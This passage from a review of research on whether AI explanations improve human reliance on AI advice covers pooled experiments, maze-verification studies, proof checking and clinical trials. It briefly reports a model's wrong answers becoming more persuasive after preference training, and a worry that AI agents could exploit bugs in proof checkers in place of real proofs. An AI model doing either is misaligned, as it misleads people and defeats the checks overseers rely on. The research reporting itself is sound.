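As with the used cars, an explanation can raise accuracy just by making people agree more often with a good model. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier experiments where advice with explanations had helped people, the model alone did better than the people using it. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the model's help, but the model was right 87% of the time. The same was true in the apartment experiments, where people missed the price by $331,000 on average without a model and by $232,000 with one, while the model missed by $200,000.

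Bansal and colleagues therefore picked tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. More than 1,600 people either judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. Some participants saw the model's recommendation and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the recommended answer to the law question.

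On all three tasks, people who saw the model's recommendation and confidence did better than either people or the model alone. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, the model was right 84% of the time, and people who saw its recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. When people also saw an explanation of the recommended answer, they were right 88% of the time. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any task compared with showing only the recommendation and confidence.

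The totals combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, by making them more willing to accept its answer in both cases. On book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because most people could see the model's mistakes on book reviews without help, and relied on it less after seeing a few.

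On reviews, highlights that a researcher chose by hand did no better than those from LIME, so the quality of the explanations doesn't seem to have been the problem. The researchers also tried showing people the case for the second most likely answer, alongside the first, whenever the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, as the researchers had hoped, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. People who doubted the model still had to work out the right answer, and each law question had four to choose from.

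This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that people lost most on the law questions by following the model in the wrong cases. An explanation that only raises or lowers how often people agree with the model can't fix that.

### The pooled evidence

A few experiments on apartments, meals and beer may not be representative. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles to measure what explanations add. The estimates below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that the first group in the comparison did better.

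| Comparison | Source | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Explained advice, against no advice | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice, against advice alone | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

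AI advice helps people a good deal, but on average a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was slightly larger, at −0.27, for tasks where people chose between fixed options, as they do in most AI-advised decisions. When people produced something, such as a text or an image, the pair did better than either alone by 0.19, though the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48.

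The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. When the task was telling bird species apart, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. When it was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. This hypothesis is consistent with the finding that physicians who did better on medical questions also found more flaws in GPT-4V's reasoning.

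Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments that included explanations and experiments that didn't. On its own, this is weak evidence because the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and models. Haag's analysis is better suited to the question because it compares people who saw explanations with people in the same study who got advice without them.

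The resulting gain of 0.09 standard deviations is tiny. In the beer review task, one standard deviation was about five percentage points, so the gain would be about half a percentage point of accuracy. It may not reflect better judgement, because Haag pooled accuracy. If the models in these studies were mostly more accurate than the people, then people who simply agreed with them more often would have scored higher.

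The gain was also smaller in more careful studies. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear assignment to groups or researchers dropping participants afterwards. The average gain was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so the true effect could be zero.

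An average near zero could result from large benefits in some settings and large harms in others. Haag found moderate variation between results, but most of it came from five unusual ones, and leaving those out barely changed the average. The kind of explanation didn't account for the variation. The estimates were 0.11 for feature importance, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could be due to chance.

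These analyses measure the effect of showing people an explanation, and people can look at an explanation without understanding it, as Baer and colleagues' participants did. The pooled studies might therefore show only that explanations rarely convey anything, which would not count against the argument. The apartment experiments can't be explained this way, because people in them demonstrably learned how the model worked.

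### Crowd workers and small payments

Most of the people in the individual experiments were online workers with no special knowledge of the task and little reason to try hard. In the first apartment experiment, participants got $2.50 regardless of how well they did. A professional who is accountable for the result might study the formula more carefully and notice the third bathroom.

However, poor motivation alone doesn't explain why people who saw the weights did worse, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random and paid them all the same. Bansal and colleagues did pay for accuracy, and explanations still brought no significant gain. They paid five cents for each correct review, plus a bonus of 50 cents for getting more than 90% right or a dollar for more than 95%. Nobody could earn the bonus by copying the model, which was right on 84% of reviews.

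There is less evidence on professionals, but it doesn't contradict the other findings. Some of Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments involved doctors, and the type of participant made no significant difference to how well the person and model did together. In the glaucoma study by Gomez and colleagues, explanations made primary-care providers rely more on wrong advice. Most experiments last less than an hour, so they can't show how someone would use a model after working with it for a year, and they provide little evidence about the slow learning that Fok and Weld think faithful explanations might bring.

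### Could participants have found the right answer?

Hullman and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2025. They argued that many of these experiments gave participants no way to find the right answer. If so, we can learn little about the explanation from a poor result. Suppose researchers ask people to predict from a short file whether a borrower will repay, but don't tell them how often such borrowers repay or how often the model is right. The participants can't work out when to override the model, so it would be unfair to call their choices bad judgement.

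The objection partly applies to the apartment experiments. During practice, participants learned the real prices of ten apartments, so they had a fair idea of how accurate the model was on ordinary ones. The only practice apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms were two studios with one bathroom each, so participants couldn't learn how much the model overvalued a second or third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment. The apartment with three bathrooms didn't exist, so it had no real price, and participants couldn't have calculated how much to take off the model's prediction. But they had good reason to take something off, and people who had only the predictions took off more. The comparison between the groups is therefore still valid, even though the exact best estimate is unknown.

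Bansal and colleagues' experiment is harder to dismiss on these grounds. They left out ambiguous reviews, and the text contained everything a reader needed. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right, so they had up to 50 chances to find out when to trust the model.

The objection matters more for the pooled results. If many of the tasks gave participants no way to tell good advice from bad, the average effect will be close to zero even if explanations help in tasks that do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of Vaccaro and colleagues' studies, found that explanations were associated with gains where participants learned the outcomes of their decisions and with losses where they didn't. So the small average is good evidence that adding an explanation to an arbitrary task does little, but much weaker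 evidence about what explanations can do in a well-chosen task.

### What newer studies change

Much of this evidence is old by the standards of AI. The experiments on apartments date from 2018, those on meals from 2020 and those on reviews from 2021. Vaccaro and colleagues' search ended in mid-2023, so few of the experiments they found could have used language models like today's. Age matters least for the apartment experiments, because a formula with two weights is no harder to understand now than it was then. It matters more for Bansal and colleagues' review experiments, because the explanations were highlighted words and the model was RoBERTa, a language model that can classify text but can't discuss it.

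Language models can now write a fluent explanation for almost any recommendation, and recent results mostly match earlier ones. GPT-5.1's explanations in the used-car experiment and the reasoning traces in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* both made people more likely to accept answers without helping them reject wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues had found much the same effect with explanations for beer reviews.

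The clearest exception is on the law school admission test, one of the tasks where explanations had misled people in 2021. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a language model's explanations helped people both when its answers were correct and when they were wrong. The two studies differ in too many ways to be sure why their results differ. One likely reason is that Bansal and colleagues' explanations were at most two sentences long and argued for the recommended answer, so readers had little to check. A longer, step-by-step explanation gives readers more places to find a mistake.

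## Checking an answer without knowing how it was produced

A reader can check a step-by-step answer to a law school question without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help a person and a model do better together only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer. On this view, an account of the model's reasoning may help a developer fix a fault, but it is little help to someone deciding whether to accept one recommendation.

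They admit that the thesis may seem obvious, since anyone who can tell whether an answer is right will know when to accept it. The word "only" is controversial because designers had hoped that explanations would also help with tasks like lending, where nobody can check the answer at the time.

### Mazes and certificates

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. A person has to decide whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit, and a model answers "yes" and draws one. The person can follow the line to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. If it does, the answer is right, even if the model found the route by luck. Without the drawing, the person would have to either trust the model or solve the maze.

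This works because finding a route takes much longer than following one. Computer scientists study the same gap in *NP problems*. These are yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a *certificate*, a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The hardest NP problems are *NP-complete*, and nobody has found a quick way to solve them.

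One NP-complete problem is deciding whether a network of dots can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked dots match. With 20 dots, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ways to assign the colours. If the network has 40 links, checking a finished colouring takes only 40 comparisons. For a person, solving a large maze is similarly much harder than checking a marked route, although a maze isn't really NP-complete, because a computer can search one quickly.

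A route can prove only a "yes" answer. If the line crosses a wall, that route fails, but the maze may have another one, so the model's "yes" could still be right. The person has to solve the maze to find out. A model that answers "no" has no route to draw and would need different evidence, such as an unbroken line of wall between the entrance and the exit.

A small change to the question can make the drawing much less useful. Suppose the maze has three exits and the person has to choose the one with the shortest route. The model recommends exit A and draws a 30-step route to it. The person can confirm that A is no more than 30 steps away but learns nothing about B and C. Fok and Weld predict that this drawing would not help the person and the model together do better than either would alone, but that drawings of the shortest routes to all three exits would.

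The second prediction seems a little optimistic. If the model draws a 40-step route to B, the person can confirm that B is at most 40 steps away, but the model may have missed a route of 25 steps. The person has to either trust that each route is the shortest or look for shortcuts. The drawings probably make that search easier, which may be enough. Fok and Weld don't require complete verification, and they expect that even a line covering 90% of the way to an exit would save enough work to be useful.

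### One sentence or the whole text

Highlighting part of a text lets readers check some answers but not others. A model asked where Albert Einstein was born might answer "Ulm" and highlight the sentence in an article that gives his birthplace. A reader who trusts the article needs only that sentence to check the answer. The highlighted praise in the film review wasn't enough to show whether the review was positive, because that depended on the rest of the text.

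### A table with no exceptions

Fok and Weld support their thesis with a table of earlier experiments. Each of its 29 rows covers one task in one study and shows whether the explanation enabled verification and whether the person and model together did better than either did alone.

| Explanation enabled verification? | Pair beat both | Pair beat both, but also did so without explanations | Pair did not beat both |
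|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The five successes involved trivia, questions with answers in Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions that people could discuss with a model. Two of the three rows in the middle column are the review and law school experiments by Bansal and colleagues.

This pattern is neat enough to call for some caution. Fok and Weld give no procedure for deciding which explanations enabled verification. The results were already available when they decided, and it is easy to see an explanation as checkable once you know that it helped.

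Some rows could be classified differently. Fok and Weld count explanations of law school questions as unverifiable, although the text of each question contains everything a reader needs to check the answer. In 2026, longer explanations of such questions helped people reject wrong answers. If we called those explanations verifiable because they helped, no result could count against the thesis.

They also accept that explanations have sometimes helped by revealing a glaring error, such as the artefact outside the lung, without verifying the answer. So "only" is too strong, though "mostly" would fit the table well.

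A better test would have people rate how checkable each explanation is before anyone knows the results, or make the same explanation easier or harder to check and measure the effect.

### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports the second kind of test, in five experiments with 731 people. It starts from the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people may as well trust the model or do the task themselves.

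Participants saw mazes with four possible exits and had to pick the one reachable from the start. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted. When the recommendation was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

In the first experiment, highlighting the route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). In large mazes (50 by 50), people with highlighted routes accepted fewer wrong recommendations and made more correct decisions. This fits the idea that over-reliance depends on how much effort checking saves, since people can solve a small maze about as easily as they can check a route through it.

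The second experiment is the best evidence for the verifiability thesis. Some participants got the AI's route as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up") beside the maze instead of a highlighted line. Both versions contained the same information, but the list took much more work to check. In medium and large mazes, people with the list accepted more wrong recommendations than people with the highlighted line, and did no better than people who had no explanation.

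The third experiment made mistakes as obvious as possible by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to 0%. Only 15 people saw this version, and each faced about three wrong recommendations, so the true rate could be somewhat higher. The result also depends on software that can detect an illegal step, and such software could reject the route without anyone having to look at it.

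In the fourth experiment, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the fifth, people valued the AI's help more when its explanations were easier to check and when the mazes were harder.

The researchers produced the recommendations and routes themselves, so participants had no real AI to understand. Participants caught mistakes because they knew that a route can't go through a wall. The experiments therefore test people's ability to check an answer separately from their understanding of how an AI produced it. But they differ from lending and medicine, where few explanations contain anything as easy to check as whether a route crosses a wall.

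### Laughlin's four conditions

Psychologists had studied a similar question about groups of people. If one member of a group finds the right answer, when can that person convince the others? Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues called an answer *demonstrable* if it meets four conditions, which Fok and Weld apply to AI advice:

1. The group agrees on a system of words or mathematics for tackling the problem.
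2. There is enough information to reach a solution within that system.
3. Members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution.
4. The member with the right answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it to the others.

Laughlin and Ellis found that when a problem meets these conditions, as many puzzles do, a group needs only one member with the right answer to solve it. A model can also supply that answer.

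The third condition matters most for people who need advice. Recognising the solution to a demonstrable problem takes less knowledge than finding it. For example, a child who couldn't solve a large maze can still follow a line drawn through it to check that it reaches the exit. Judging GPT-4V's medical reasoning, by contrast, seemed to take about as much knowledge as finding the answer.

Lending fails the second condition. Fok and Weld class it as a *judgmental* task, a group that also includes questions of taste, where people can aim only for consensus. That doesn't quite fit repayment, which will have a definite answer in a few years. The officer's file doesn't contain that answer, so nobody can yet verify the prediction as a whole. But the file may settle smaller questions, such as whether the applicant's debts exceed 45% of her income, and a model could help him verify those.

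### An unfaithful proof and a faithful formula

If a person can check the answer, the explanation doesn't have to describe how the model found it. Suppose a model's answer is that 8,633 is not a prime number because it equals 89 × 97. Perhaps the model retrieved the answer from memory and worked out the multiplication afterwards. The explanation would then be unfaithful, but anyone could still confirm the answer by multiplying the two numbers. Fok and Weld make the same point about people, who often reach an answer by intuition and only later construct an argument, which can still be a valid proof.

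The bank's formula, by contrast, is completely faithful, but the officer can use it to verify only the score, not whether the applicant will repay. If a model of the same kind had thousands of weights, he couldn't even check the arithmetic in a reasonable time.

Some researchers still regard faithfulness as essential. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that unfaithful explanations may give people unjustified confidence and hide how a model fails. Faithfulness matters more when an answer is harder to check. Lending decisions are very hard to check, so the rationale about the applicant's short time in her job could reassure an officer while concealing the real reason for the refusal. The risk is much smaller with 89 × 97, because the reader can check the answer without trusting the explanation.

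### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

*Justified or Just Convincing?* proposes a measure of how much a language model's written justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A rater first judges whether an answer is correct from the question and answer alone. The same rater, or another one, then judges it with the justification. The answers fall into four groups, according to whether the model was right and whether the first judgement was right. The score is the share of second judgements that were correct in each group, averaged over the four groups.

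These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on school arithmetic problems:

| | First judgement right | First judgement wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 0.938 | 0.809 |
| **Model wrong** | 0.781 | 0.562 |

The score is the average of four numbers, (0.938 + 0.809 + 0.781 + 0.562) / 4 = 0.773. The lowest is for wrong answers that raters had accepted at first, where they recognised the mistake 56.2% of the time after reading the justification.

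Averaging the four cells keeps a careless rater from scoring well just because the model is usually right. If a model is right on 90% of questions, a rater who accepts every answer will also be right 90% of the time. That rater's four shares would be 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average to 0.5, the same score as for guessing.

The researchers also tested 19 university students on 40 answers to competition mathematics problems. Each student judged eight answers without the justification and eight others with it. They were right 83.6% of the time without the justification and 80.9% with it. With only about 150 judgements of each kind, the difference could easily be chance, but the justifications didn't help much. The students had to pass a mathematics test to take part, so they could probably work out many of the answers without help.

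Language models rated everything else, because collecting that many human judgements would have been impractical. The models agreed moderately with the students, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The remaining results are therefore only a rough guide to what people would do.

Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models often had lower scores, mostly because raters found their wrong answers harder to recognise. This may be partly because a strong model gets easy questions right, so its remaining mistakes are on hard ones. But wrong answers from one small model, Tulu 3.1 8B, also became harder to recognise during training. After a stage that teaches the model to give responses people prefer, raters recognised 60.2% of the wrong arithmetic answers they had first accepted, down from 71.7% before that stage. The researchers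 suspect that the training made wrong answers sound more convincing.

Changing the style of a justification did not reliably help. The researchers tried numbered steps, simpler language, more formal writing and wording that matched the model's confidence. On school arithmetic, simplifying the text lowered the score by up to 0.08. Two other methods did help:

- **Reflect-and-rephrase:** another model compares the answer with alternative answers to the same question, then rewrites the justification to point out where they disagree. This raised scores on mathematics by 0.02 to 0.08.
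- **Oracle-rephrase:** a stronger model checks each factual claim in the justification and marks the doubtful ones. This raised scores on factual questions by 0.03 to 0.09.

Both methods work by adding information that was not in the original justification, as Chacha Chen and colleagues' proof would suggest. Oracle-rephrase is limited, though, because someone with access to a stronger model could ask it for the answer directly, and because the reader has to trust that model's fact-checking.

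### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics provides the clearest case of checking an answer without knowing how it was produced. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge published no version for human readers because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

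Such a proof is called a *formal proof*, which Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines as a proof that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers normally do the checking because there are so many steps. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the day after its release.

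*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes an independent check of all 175,187 files in the proof. A second checking program checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend and found no errors. The proof has 17 million lines, more than anyone could read in a day, but nobody needed to know how Claude works to check it.

Rubinstein has also begun a guide for human readers. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. Mathematicians had therefore verified that the hypothesis was true while understanding very little of its justification, and before anyone had finished explaining it in ordinary mathematical language.

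They did have to trust that the formal statement was the right one. A checker confirms that the code proves the theorem stated in it, but a person has to make sure that this is the intended theorem. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement.

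This matters in practice. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post that appeared eight days before the proof, warns that readers should run several tests before relying on Lean code written by AI. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mastodon, the post discusses 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but someone who heard only that the paper came with Lean code might well have assumed so.

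The checker also has to work. Lean relies on a small program called the *kernel*, which has to approve every proof. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to.

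Mathematicians guard against this by running the same proof through several checkers written by different people. A false proof would then have to exploit a flaw in every one of them. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound. Both con-leche and Lean's kernel accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

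Someone still has to understand how the checker works, though not how the model works. A checker is far smaller than Claude, people can test it on any number of other proofs, and it works the same way no matter who or what wrote the proof.

### Court files

A court can't get a formal proof that someone owes a debt, but a model can show where in the file the evidence is. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on debt collection cases in Los Angeles. A *default judgment* is a ruling for the side that sued because the other side never responded. Staff are supposed to check each request against a list of legal requirements, and they have about four minutes per case. Worledge and colleagues found that of 188 judgments the court had granted, 4% had defects that should have prevented them entirely.

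Their assistant uses GPT-4.1, a language model, to search the files, which average about 55 pages. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the relevant passages. For example, it may report that the debtor last paid on 4 December 2022 and quote the sentence with that date. The software looks for each quotation in the original file and discards any that it can't find. The user can open the page and read the highlighted passage.

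This divides a legal decision into smaller questions that the user can often answer from the file. The user needs to know some law to see why the date matters (the creditor has four years to sue) but doesn't need to know how GPT-4.1 found the date.

The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. Students who had the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often, a relative improvement of 6.0%, and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. The table shows the students' accuracy on four of the seven requirements and the assistant's accuracy when nobody reviewed its recommendations.

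| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The gains were largest where students would otherwise have had to search many pages for a fact, as the effort-based explanation predicts. Students with the assistant did better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three points, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is encouraging evidence, but not proof, that students and the assistant do better together than either does alone.

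Every student who had the assistant also had its quotations, so the trial can't show how much the quotations helped. Some of the improvement may have come from following an assistant that was more accurate than the students. The students caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that they would probably have avoided on their own.

Like a route through a maze, a quotation can prove only that something exists. A quoted date proves that the file contains the date. But if the assistant reports that the file has no evidence for something, it has nothing to quote, and the user has to search the pages or trust that the assistant didn't miss any.

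### Evidence and explanations side by side

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) compared how people use evidence and explanations when they have both. They asked 208 online participants to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants decided whether to use each verdict or do more research, and could open the two documents the AI had relied on.

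All participants saw the verdict and how certain the AI was. One group saw nothing else, another also read reasons for the verdict, and a third group read reasons for the level of certainty.

| What participants saw | Opened both documents for every claim | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty | 83% | 73% | 36% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 57% | 76% | 39% |
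| Reasons for the certainty | 55% | 71% | 32% |

People reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions and the AI's explanation in 51.8%. Those who were shown written explanations opened fewer documents, but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's right or wrong verdicts. In some cases, the explanation may have summarised the documents well enough that people did not need to open them. Some participants also compared the explanation with the documents and noticed where the AI had misread them.

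Overall, people in the fact-checking study were about 2.4 times as likely to reject a wrong verdict as a right one. For people judging used cars, the ratio was only 1.3 to 1.6. The tasks are too different for a firm comparison, and people in the fact-checking study could reject a verdict without giving their own answer. Everyone in that study had access to the documents, so it can't show how much the documents helped.

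Convenience probably made participants more likely to check the documents. In earlier studies where the evidence was behind links to other websites, people followed the links only 10% to 28% of the time. In this study, the documents opened in the same window, and all but three of the 208 participants looked at one or more.

Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Several still said they found it hard to trust documents from unknown sources. Some tried to guess where the text came from, and took statistics as a sign that the source was respectable. Participants could check whether the AI had read its documents correctly, but to know whether the claim was true, they also had to know whether the documents were accurate.

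## What a user has to know about the task, the model and themselves

Few recommendations come with evidence that shows whether they are right, so a doctor reading an X-ray or an officer deciding on a loan usually has to judge the advice by what they already know. Knowledge of how the model works is one of four kinds they can draw on. The others are knowledge of the task, of the cases in which the model tends to fail, and of how good they are at the task themselves.

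### Landing a probe on Mars

In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) tested whether people use advice better when they know more about the situation but nothing more about the adviser. In two experiments with 90 people each, participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe or abort. They studied six charts of the planned descent, showing things such as speed and heating, and made a provisional decision. They then saw the "AI Mission Computer" recommendation and made a final decision.

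Some participants saw only the charts. The others first saw the conditions for landing: where the navigation satellites were, whether there were dust storms, and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. The computer supposedly used the same facts, so these participants knew its inputs but not how it arrived at a recommendation.

In the first experiment, the computer was always right. Before they saw its recommendation, people who knew the conditions mostly agreed with it 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 60% to 85% for people who didn't. Once they had seen the recommendation, all the groups agreed with it about 90% of the time, so people who didn't know the conditions did about as well as those who did.

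In the second experiment, the computer was right only 60% of the time. It failed in particular weather conditions, which the researchers didn't reveal. Knowing the conditions made no significant difference to how often people agreed with the computer overall (p = 0.08), but it clearly reduced agreement when the computer was wrong (p = 0.0006), towards 40%.

The journal version, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, concludes that participants could pinpoint the computer's limitations. They may have done so, since the weather was among the facts they saw. But they also had more evidence about whether it was safe to land, so they could have rejected bad advice without noticing any pattern in it. They had also heard the computer's assessment of the conditions, which was always correct even when its recommendation was wrong.

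*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared giving people the conditions with explaining the recommendation. Its 180 participants worked with the 60% computer and got the conditions, a one-sentence explanation, both or neither. A typical explanation was that the heating looked risky and the landing figures looked particularly bad. People with neither made the right decision about 70% of the time, compared with about 80% for people with either or both. People who had only the explanation changed their minds to match the computer slightly more often than people who knew the conditions.

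Explanations worked about as well as facts about the task. They may have worked because they referred to charts on the screen. When the computer was wrong, its explanation referred to charts that were ambiguous or contradicted it, and anyone who looked at them could see the problem. The comparison is less reliable, though, because Srivastava and Feigh took the results for two of the four groups from their earlier experiments instead of randomly assigning everyone at the same time.

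### Biased advice on chest X-rays

Fok and Weld's best example of a useful explanation was a highlighted artefact outside the lung. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested something very similar in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), with 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

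Each clinician diagnosed two patients without help and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* describes another that overestimated heart failure in patients with obesity. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of the X-ray that mattered most to the prediction. For the age-biased model, the heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

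Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost with each model.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary model** | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, heatmaps improved clinicians' accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped a little. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were with no model.

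The clinicians knew that pneumonia affects the lungs, but many of them probably didn't know how a model like this goes wrong. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% were unaware that a model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. To interpret a patch of colour over the bones, a clinician has to think of bone density as a sign of age and suspect that the model has been using age as a shortcut. Someone who has never heard of such shortcuts may well take the patch for an imprecise drawing of the lung.

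### Later trials with language models

The heatmaps were crude, whereas a language model can explain a diagnosis in words. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis.

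Radiologists who read the model's chain of thought did best, with accuracy 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's mistakes.

Their figures on wrong advice don't support this very well. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with the chain of thought and 30.6% with the plain diagnosis. Part of the gain may have come from the advice itself, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with a chain of thought and 75% with a plain diagnosis. The chain of thought brought no significant benefit in cases where all three forms of advice were right or all were wrong, although this comparison left out many of the cases where advice could make a difference.

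The list of possible diagnoses was harmful. Radiologists who saw it followed its top suggestion 80.0% of the time when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. This is surprising, because doctors normally draw up such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also found that physicians who had seen a model's misleading answer about a rare blood disease often failed to improve on their first diagnosis, and that showing them the model's chain of thought afterwards didn't reduce the effect. The study's estimates are very imprecise, so it adds only a little to the evidence.

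General training in AI isn't enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that about 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult the recommendations.

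Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. They might have done even worse without it. But they needed to know which three recommendations to distrust, and the course could only teach them that language models make mistakes.

### How far expertise protects people

Experts are harder to mislead, as one would expect if judging advice takes knowledge of the task, but the difference is smaller than one might hope. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

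| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
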